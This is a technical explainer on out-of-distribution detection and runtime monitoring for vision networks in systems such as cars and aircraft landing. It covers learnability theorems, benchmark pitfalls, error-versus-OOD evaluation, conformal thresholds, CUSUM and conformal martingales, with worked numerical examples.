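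### Why generative models don't solve the problem

Some checks use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data, to estimate the density $p(x)$ and flag inputs where it is low. The density should be high where training data are common, but such models sometimes assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so the check can miss them.

Part of the trouble is that low density alone doesn't show that an input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

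$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density at −3 is about one-twelfth of that at 2, so a density check ranks −3 as more unusual. This order is wrong because 2 is more likely than −3 to be an unfamiliar input: the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0003 at −3.

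A better model of the training data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's ImageNet features, then deliberately made the distributions' shape less accurate. As the fit to familiar data got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

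One proposed repair is to use the ratio of two densities, which Zhang and Wischik defend as principled in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, but someone still has to choose a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution. Another, described in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), uses a model that converts each image reversibly into noise. Familiar images should become ordinary Gaussian noise, so the check tests whether the noise looks Gaussian. This avoids using the density directly, but it still requires unfamiliar images to produce atypical noise.

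### How defenders of OOD detection reply

One reply is that detectors are useful even if they don't determine whether an input came from a different distribution. *GradPCA* (2025) proposes flagging any input outside the region occupied by the training data, regardless of its source. This definition needs no second distribution, and it is closer to the practical goal of finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail.

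*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* recommends using detectors mainly for subtle changes in appearance that make a network less accurate. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using them this way reduced the estimated cost per patient by more than 40%.

Others expect better features to reduce the problem. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that features from large general-purpose image models outperformed those from ImageNet networks by a large margin. Li and colleagues also found that results improved with scale, so the dispute is partly about how much remaining error is acceptable.

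These replies are strongest for changes in appearance and for objects quite unlike the training classes. They barely address the dog with a cat's features, because those features lie inside the region the training data occupy.

### What the learnability theorems prove

Several teams have asked whether any algorithm could solve the problem in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the training set grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

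Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone is provably impossible if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be anything. The difficulty arises when the two overlap, so that the same image could come from either. The best decision on such an image depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which cannot be learned from familiar training data.

Even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection remains unlearnable if the detector has limited complexity, as a neural network of fixed size does, and can accept infinitely many different inputs. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even at 32 × 32 pixels there are 256^3072 possible colour images, far more than any realistic training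 set could cover.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the detector's complexity and found that non-overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs still doesn't guarantee that a detector can be learned. Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and the unfamiliar input is always the missing number. No finite sample shows which number is missing. A detector that accepts the whole interval misses every unfamiliar input, while one that accepts only the numbers it has seen rejects nearly every familiar input.

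Detection becomes possible if there is a gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can then accept only inputs that are less than that distance from a training example, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour check. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it covers more of the familiar region as the training set grows.

Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Under the weaker one, the algorithm eventually succeeds, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. Under the stronger one, that number is fixed in advance for all the distributions considered.

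| Assumption about the inputs | Does an algorithm eventually succeed? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
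| No overlap, and a familiar region without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, with familiar inputs spread out and not concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

Their no-free-lunch theorem explains many of the negative entries in the last column. It applies when the familiar and unfamiliar regions could divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, and nothing is known about how inputs are spread within each region. Under these conditions, no fixed number of training examples is enough for every case. The theorem places no limit on the detector's complexity, so it applies to larger networks too.

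*GradPCA* contains a simpler theorem of the same name, which shows that any fixed detector does no better than guessing on some distribution of unfamiliar inputs. In the worst case, the detector accepts every unfamiliar input. If it also accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it would be right 47.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary unfamiliar inputs, such as a dog on the road, are not chosen to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That gap must also be present in whatever the check measures. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but the three-class network removed most of that difference from its features.

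### Success on one benchmark may not transfer

Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Measurements by Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) support this. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, they tested several checks on a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The table gives each check's AUROC on five unfamiliar sets. The first two closely resemble ImageNet, and the other three resemble it less.

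| Check | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The nearest-neighbour check has an AUROC of 0.96 on textures but only 0.63 on images like those in SSB-Hard, where plain softmax does better. An engineer who tested only on textures would choose the nearest-neighbour check, even if the live system receives images like those in SSB-Hard.

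How well a check detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes over 20% of the variation in detection performance to the pairing of network and check. It also finds that training methods that make a network more accurate can make detection worse. A test result therefore applies only to the check, network and kinds of input tested. *AP-OOD* (2026) acknowledges that a large portion of plausible unfamiliar inputs remains untested.

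Test sets can also be faulty. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 when testing whether a document classifier's check flagged memos as unfamiliar. But the classifier had trained on memos, and the check's reference data included them, so the check correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Engineers can test their own systems the same way, by leaving out one class at a time, retraining, and seeing whether the check flags it. The classes they leave out should include some that closely resemble the rest, because those are the hardest to detect.

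### Inputs that someone has altered

An attacker can also change an input slightly so that the system accepts it when it shouldn't, or so that the check raises a false alarm and the system stops working.

Defences meant to stop detectors from accepting unfamiliar inputs help only partly. Even ROSS, which uses noisy copies of each image, ranked more than a quarter of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order under attack.

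Atienza and colleagues took a different approach with SPADE, a check based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, such as the highest waves in a storm. SPADE measures how far each training example's features lie from a near neighbour in the same class, then fits a curve to the largest of these distances. For each live input, SPADE measures the distance to the input's neighbours in the predicted class and rejects the prediction if that distance is extreme on the curve.

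SPADE comes with a guarantee for familiar images that someone has altered to get the wrong label. With a chosen probability, it either rejects the altered image or the alteration was at least this large:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{accept}}}{K}$$

Here $d_{\text{between}}$ is a distance that examples of the two classes nearly always exceed, $d_{\text{accept}}$ is the largest distance that SPADE accepts, and $K$ is an upper bound on how far the features move per unit of change in the image. If $d_{\text{between}}$ is 1.0, $d_{\text{accept}}$ is 0.4 and $K$ is 50, an alteration smaller than 0.012 is unlikely to succeed.

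The guarantee is weak when $K$ is large, as it can be in deep networks, and it disappears if the classes aren't far enough apart. It also covers only altered copies of training images, so it doesn't apply to live camera images or to images of unfamiliar objects that someone has altered to look familiar.

In tests on altered CIFAR-10 images, SPADE's average AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.858 for an ordinary nearest-neighbour check. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered images, SPADE also rejected 54% of normal images on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100, which is too many for most controllers to work with.

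Forced alarms have received less attention. SPADE's guarantee doesn't protect against them, because a check that rejects every input would satisfy it. For a plain nearest-neighbour check, though, similar reasoning shows that an alteration smaller than $(\tau - d)/K$ can't trigger an alarm on a familiar input at distance $d$, where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 and $K = 50$, an input at 0.1 is safe from alterations below 0.006, but one at 0.39 is safe only from those below 0.0002. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised inputs but reduces this margin for every familiar input. If the system responds to an alarm by stopping a vehicle in traffic, an attacker may be able to cause harm just by triggering one.

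## Does a flag mean that the prediction is wrong?

A flag shows that an input is unusual, but not whether the network's output is reliable enough for the planning software to use. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a check by how well it rejects wrong outputs, not by how well it recognises OOD inputs.

They define a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

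$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so each has its own scope, but whether an input is OOD depends only on the training data.

The same energy score or Mahalanobis distance can serve either goal, so the proposal doesn't require new checks. Only the test changes, because researchers label each test input by whether the model's prediction is right instead of whether the input is familiar.

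Ferreira and colleagues point out that correctness is easy to judge for a class label but harder for a number. No steering angle is exactly right, so engineers must choose a tolerance. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues accepted a detection only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of their combined area. Most applications require only 50%, a threshold that would have given the same network a larger scope.

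### Four possible cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the output can be right or wrong. The table shows the four combinations for a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Input and output | Example | Decision of a perfect OOD detector | Cost of a mistaken decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Accept (correct) | The system loses a good output |
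| Familiar and wrong | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" | Accept (mistaken) | An error reaches the controller |
| Unfamiliar and right | A photograph of a cat at four times the brightness, still labelled "cat" | Flag (mistaken) | The system loses a good output |
| Unfamiliar and wrong | A picture of a dinosaur, with any of the ten labels | Flag (correct) | An error reaches the controller |

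Even a perfect OOD detector will reject some correct predictions and accept some wrong ones. In a car, rejecting a correct prediction might cause needless braking, while accepting a wrong one might mean failing to detect a pedestrian.

Real detectors also struggle to separate the two kinds of unfamiliar input. The 2023 paper *ImageNet-OOD* examined seven detectors, and none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many correctly classified images whose appearance had changed.

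### Where does "out of distribution" begin?

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured one network's accuracy at each step. If a check flagged every image at a given brightness, it would discard some correct outputs for each error it caught. The last column below gives that number, calculated from their figures.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Correct outputs discarded per error caught |
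|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 0.937 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.6 |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no obvious point at which the images become OOD. At factor 2, the network makes about three times as many errors as on the original images, but it is still right four times out of five. Someone has to choose which images count as OOD, and a detector's test results will depend on that choice.

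One could instead call a set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below a fixed limit. With a limit of 80%, factor 2 would be in-distribution and factor 3 would be OOD. This removes the ambiguity, but the label then depends on the network. It also describes a whole set of images, so a controller can't use it to decide what to do with the latest one.

In the same month, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently made a similar argument in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape from a breed missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can easily check whether the network labelled it "ape".

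Jaeger and colleagues also object that standard OOD tests count it as a mistake when a check gives a high OOD score to a familiar image that the network misclassifies, even though rejecting the image would have prevented an error.

### How many errors would a perfect OOD detector catch?

Guérin and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. They paired each training dataset with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with brighter, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested two network architectures on each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 cases.

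Researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging every image from the OOD datasets and no others. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. All the errors it missed were on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share and discarded many correct outputs.

Altered images are harder to handle because many of the network's predictions on them are still correct. Suppose a test based on the brightness figures contains 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 at factor 3. The network makes 63 errors on the ordinary images and 448 on the altered ones. The perfect OOD detector flags every altered image, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors (88%) but also discards 552 correct outputs.

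These percentages also depend heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 inputs show a new class, and the network is wrong on 6.3% of the other 990. It then makes about 62 errors on familiar inputs and 10 on unfamiliar ones, so the perfect detector catches only 14% of the roughly 72 errors. The experiment's figure of nearly 93% would be far too high for a system that rarely receives OOD inputs.

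### The best check depends on the goal

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real checks in pairs across all 54 cases, first on detecting OOD inputs and then on detecting errors. The checks were softmax, energy, ReAct variants of those two, Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor. ReAct caps the largest feature values before the network computes its logits.

The rankings for catching errors and for catching OOD inputs differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching OOD inputs. ReAct also helped more clearly with errors. A team that chose its check from OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

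More recent results show larger reversals. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) used AUROC to measure how well various scores separate ImageNet networks' wrong predictions from their correct ones. The images were corrupted, unusually difficult or in another style, such as drawings.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
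| fDBD | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Plain softmax beats every established feature score here, and on the first network two of those scores are worse than guessing. Jaeger and colleagues likewise found that softmax was the best method overall in a large benchmark. Shin and Kim's images all belong to classes the networks were trained on, so their results don't show how well the scores would work on a new class.

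CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, combines the softmax score with a feature distance. Like DIME, it isolates the part of the features that lies off a flat surface. It then measures the distance from that part to the 100th-closest training example of the predicted class. It converts both the distance and the softmax score to percentiles and gives softmax most of the weight.

CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 test conditions on the study's main measure, but the gains in the table are below 0.01. It also can't detect an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class, as with the dog that has a cat's features.

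### Leaving the network's mistakes out of the reference data

If a check is meant to find errors, its reference data should contain only inputs that the network gets right, because otherwise the check treats some of the network's mistakes as normal. One of the networks in Guérin and colleagues' experiment misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these images often lay far from the rest of their class in a two-dimensional plot of the features.

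A few misclassified images can greatly affect a box monitor. If a neuron's values lie between 0 and 5 for every correctly classified image, but one misclassified image reaches 9, the box stretches to 9. The monitor then accepts a live value of 8, which it would otherwise have flagged.

Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple box monitor with and without the training images that the network had misclassified. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. In both versions, about 68% of the outputs that the monitor rejected were wrong, although a statistical test detected a very slight decline. The improvement is small but consistent, and it takes almost no extra work because engineers already have the labels for the training data.

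### Why keep OOD detection?

When an input belongs to a new class, no output can be right, so flagging the input never discards a correct prediction. OOD detection and error detection therefore have the same goal for new classes. The disagreement is about familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions.

Dario, Guérin and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because correct labels are missing during operation. A working monitor must therefore rely on an indirect sign of error, such as an unfamiliar input.

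This objection does little to weaken Guérin and colleagues' proposal, because the proposal concerns testing, where labels are available. But a test covers only the errors it contains, and the researchers recommend including OOD inputs when testing for errors.

Dario and colleagues now treat the two kinds of monitor as complementary. In the runway study, a check on the image alone caught many corrupted images that a check on the network's logits missed. Corruption can disturb the logits along with the prediction, so a check that depends on the logits may fail when the network does.

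The third argument is that a correct output may be luck. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. They argue that a change in appearance can hide the details needed for a diagnosis. The network may still give the correct label, but a doctor would have no good reason to trust it.

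Suppose that ink hides the lesion in 100 images, half of the lesions are malignant, and the network does no better than chance, so it is right about 50 times. A perfect OMS monitor would accept those correct outputs, but no real monitor could distinguish them from the incorrect ones. Rejecting all 100 is sensible if a wrong diagnosis is worse than having to ask for another photograph, yet an OMS test would count about half of those rejections as mistakes.

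This argument applies only when the input has lost the necessary information, so it does not cover a brightened image of a cat that the network still recognises from its shape. A high OOD score also does not reliably show how much a change has harmed accuracy. In Anthony and colleagues' tests with different colours of ink, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

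A system can also use two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks whether the input is familiar, then whether the predicted label is likely to be right, and accepts the output only if it passes both tests. The evaluation counts every accepted OOD input and every accepted misclassification as a failure. The separate OOD score helped noticeably with inputs very different from the training data, but only marginally with similar ones.

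### Checking that the runway is there

A 2026 proposal for landing aircraft uses a different test of whether an output deserves trust. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, check whether the network has found the features it normally relies on. Their network locates the four corners of a runway, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The method has four steps:

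1. **Break the features into parts.** The network divides an image into 256 patches and produces 384 features for each. An algorithm learns 512 directions in feature space, called atoms, and approximates each patch as a combination of at most eight.
2. **Separate content from style.** The images come from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite or aerial imagery. Atoms that appear about equally often in all four count as content, such as runway edges and markings. Atoms concentrated in one or two sources count as style, such as colour or texture.
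3. **Measure what the network relies on.** In the main network, content atoms accounted for 82% of the estimated influence on the predicted corners.
4. **Check each live image.** The monitor combines the patch features, giving most weight to the patches that the network used to locate the corners. It then finds which atoms are present and calculates the probability that the image is in scope.

The last step uses the formula

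$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability. Because of the limits on $b$ and $\beta_j$, the monitor classifies an image as untrustworthy by default, and each atom it finds can only raise the probability. With $b = -3$ and two atoms weighted 2 and 2.5, the probability is 0.05 if neither is present, 0.27 if only the first is, and 0.82 if both are.

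Fitting this formula selected about 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were content atoms. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.96. Unlike a distance score, it can also list the expected features that are missing, which could help a safety reviewer investigate an alarm.

However, unlike Guérin and colleagues, Valentin and colleagues call an image "out-of-model-scope" if it lacks the features that the network needs, whether or not the network's output is wrong. Their test compared crops that contained a runway with crops from the same images that left out all four corners of the runway. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway.

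The network can also be wrong when the runway is in view. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels may shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The average corner error was more than 1.9 pixels on half of the runway test images, yet the monitor's test classified all of these images as in scope. The researchers present the monitor as an addition to OOD detection, and caution that an artefact common to all four image sources, such as clear skies, could be mistaken for content.

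## How should the alarm threshold be set for a stream of inputs?

Engineers usually set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on a calibration set of in-distribution inputs. If the 99th percentile is 4.2, the check flags any live input that scores above 4.2, and about 1% of in-distribution inputs should cause a false alarm. That may be good enough for single photographs. A camera that delivers 20 images a second is harder, because even a small error rate produces many alarms and successive images are nearly alike.

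### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes the percentile method exact. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse its use for finding outliers. For a live input $x$ and $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}|}{n + 1}$$

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the live score. The p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005, so a check that flags p-values of 0.01 or less would flag the input.

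The "plus one" counts the live input along with the calibration examples. If the input comes from the same source as they do, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds for any score, as long as the live and calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A check with a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration examples. With only 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the check could never raise an alarm.

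The guarantee covers false alarms but not detection. A check that ignored the image and returned a random number could also have a false alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of OOD inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that no calibration method can guarantee that a monitor detects failures unless engineers have failure data or make assumptions about the OOD cases. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses labelled examples to provide a detection guarantee. It calibrates on runs that each contain the event to be detected, and guarantees with a chosen probability that the monitor will catch every instance in a new run. The new run must come from the same source as the calibration runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover events that nobody foresaw.

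The false alarm guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They have only one, and its scores may happen to be a little low or high. For a limit $\alpha$, the actual false alarm rate with one calibration set follows a known distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

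With 999 calibration examples and a 1% limit, the actual false alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 9,999 examples, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the formula by splitting about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets and measuring the false alarm rate that each set produced on the remaining images. The spread of these rates was very close to the predicted one.

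Engineers who need more certainty that the false alarm rate will stay below a target can tighten the limit. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a limit that achieves this with a chosen probability. With 999 examples, a target of 1% and a probability of 90%, the limit falls from 0.01 to 0.006. The check will then miss some OOD inputs that it would have caught with the original limit.

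### Why most flags are false

At 20 inputs a second, a system processes 72,000 inputs an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 720 false alarms an hour. If one input in 10,000 is OOD and the check catches 95% of those, it catches about 7 an hour. Fewer than 1% of its roughly 727 hourly flags are then correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, the check catches a share $d$ of them and the false alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of correct flags is

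$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, assuming the check still caught 95% of OOD inputs. A conformal threshold that strict needs more than 10,000 calibration examples, and in practice it would also lower the detection rate.

Another option is to raise an alarm only after three flags in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of three consecutive false flags would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about 0.07 false alarms an hour. Waiting for the third flag would delay the alarm by two frames, or 100 ms.

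But consecutive frames aren't independent. If an odd-looking road sign triggers the check, it will probably do so in every frame until the vehicle passes it. Suppose false flags come in runs of 20 frames. The 720 false flags an hour then form 36 runs, and each run satisfies the three-in-a-row rule, so the system raises 36 false alarms an hour. That is about 500 times the rate calculated for independent frames.

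### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The three-in-a-row rule also ignores how unusual each frame is. A score just below the threshold resets the count, even if dozens of frames in a row have scored nearly as high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h$$

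Here $x_t$ is the score for frame $t$, rescaled so that in-distribution scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the allowance $k$ in every frame keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't delay a later alarm.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 2, a steady score of 1.3 adds 0.8 per frame and raises an alarm on the third frame. A single spike of 2 adds only 1.5, which is too little to raise an alarm.

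| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for scores of 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 (alarm) | |
| Total for scores of 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If in-distribution scores follow a standard normal distribution, a single-frame threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false alarm rate. A steady score of 1.3 would never trigger an alarm.

A limit of 2 keeps the example short but is much too low for a vehicle. Bourazas (2026), in lecture notes titled *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of frames between false alarms:

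$$\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 2, a false alarm occurs about every 39 frames, or every two seconds. Reducing this to one an hour requires a limit of about 9.3. With that limit, the steady score of 1.3 raises an alarm on the twelfth frame, after 0.6 seconds.

The best allowance is half the shift that engineers want to detect. CUSUM then detects that shift at least as soon as any other method with the same average time between false alarms. A single-frame threshold reacts faster to a large, sudden change, so engineers often run it alongside CUSUM, as Bourazas notes. CUSUM also estimates that the change began in the frame after the total was last at zero. A controller could use this estimate to decide which recent outputs to distrust.

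These calculations assume independent scores. In one of the lecture's examples, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gave one every 38 when each observation had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The standard remedy is to predict each score from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are closer to independent.

### Conformal martingales

Conformal martingales accumulate p-values instead of raw scores. For a fixed number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the method starts at 1 and multiplies by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$ for each new p-value. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 reduces it to 56% of its previous value. If the inputs are exchangeable, the average factor is exactly 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. A run of small p-values makes it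 grow very quickly. Because the best $\varepsilon$ is not known in advance, a common version averages over all of them:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

In the ideal case, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the system runs. A limit on single frames doesn't give this protection, because its false alarms keep adding up.

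Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two detectors based on this idea:

- **Reconstruction detector.** A variational autoencoder produces several slightly different reconstructions of each image. The error of each reconstruction gives one p-value, and the p-values for one image give one martingale value. A CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of these values over time.
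- **Distance detector.** A second kind of network learns to map in-distribution images close to a central point. The distance from that point gives one p-value per frame, and the detector computes the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames.

The tests used an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h, while a network estimated the distance from camera images at 20 frames a second. The network was trained on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Rain stayed below that level in 108 test episodes and rose above it in 92. The rain affected only the images, not the road, but in one episode the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

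Neither detector missed any of the 92 rainy episodes, and each raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. After the rain passed 20, the reconstruction detector took an average of about 18 to 20 frames to raise an alarm, and the distance detector took about 12 to 21. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 18 frames. Some of that delay is harmless, because the rain increased gradually and the network's errors were still small when the rain passed 20.

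At these settings, raising the limit reduced false alarms but increased delay. For the distance detector with a five-frame window, raising the limit from 8 to 9 removed one of two false alarms but added almost six frames of delay. With a 20-frame window, raising it from 16 to 17 removed the only false alarm and added just over one frame of delay.

The low false alarm counts don't establish a low hourly rate, because they come from so little driving. An episode lasted about seven seconds, so the 108 episodes without heavy rain add up to roughly 13 minutes. Even a setting with no false alarms in that time could have a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the limits by searching for settings with a short delay, rather than deriving them from a guaranteed false alarm rate. That search requires OOD episodes.

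Such a guarantee would have been hard to justify anyway. The 2020 paper treated the p-values from one image's reconstructions as independent. In a longer study, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) state that these p-values are dependent because all the reconstructions come from the same image. They also found that the correlation between frames in the braking test stayed above 0.1 until the frames were more than nine apart.

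The 2022 results still support accumulating evidence across frames. The reconstruction detector's martingale values for in-distribution and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, so a threshold on single frames would have caused many false alarms. With CUSUM added, there were almost none. One remaining problem was a speed limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Giving more weight to the pixels that influenced the distance estimate reduced the reaction to the sign but added about four frames of delay.

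Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their method on real recordings from a Ford research vehicle, with 50 in-distribution and 50 OOD episodes. They had no false alarms and missed at most one episode. Average detection delays were 10 to 16 frames, or roughly 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at the camera's seven frames a second. The test was fairly easy because the training images showed cloudy motorways and the OOD images showed sunny residential streets.

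Accumulating p-values can also inflate the false alarm rate when frames are independent, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every p-value will be slightly too small and the error will build up. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect for Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values. With three times as many live inputs as calibration examples, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. By their formula, the rate would be about 28% for a test that used 10,000 calibration examples and combined the p-values from an hour of frames at 20 a second.

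### Calibrating on whole runs

Recent work on robots avoids the problem of correlated frames by treating a whole run as one example. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores over the latest 50 samples and records the highest smoothed score from each successful run. If engineers set the threshold so that 5% of these runs exceed it, about 5% of new successful runs should contain a false alarm. This holds however strongly the frames within a run are correlated, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

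This needs more data, because a 1% limit requires at least 99 complete runs, which for a car might mean 99 trips. According to the paper, the guarantee also no longer holds when hardware wears, sensors drift or conditions change, so engineers may have to recalibrate a system that stays in service for a long time.

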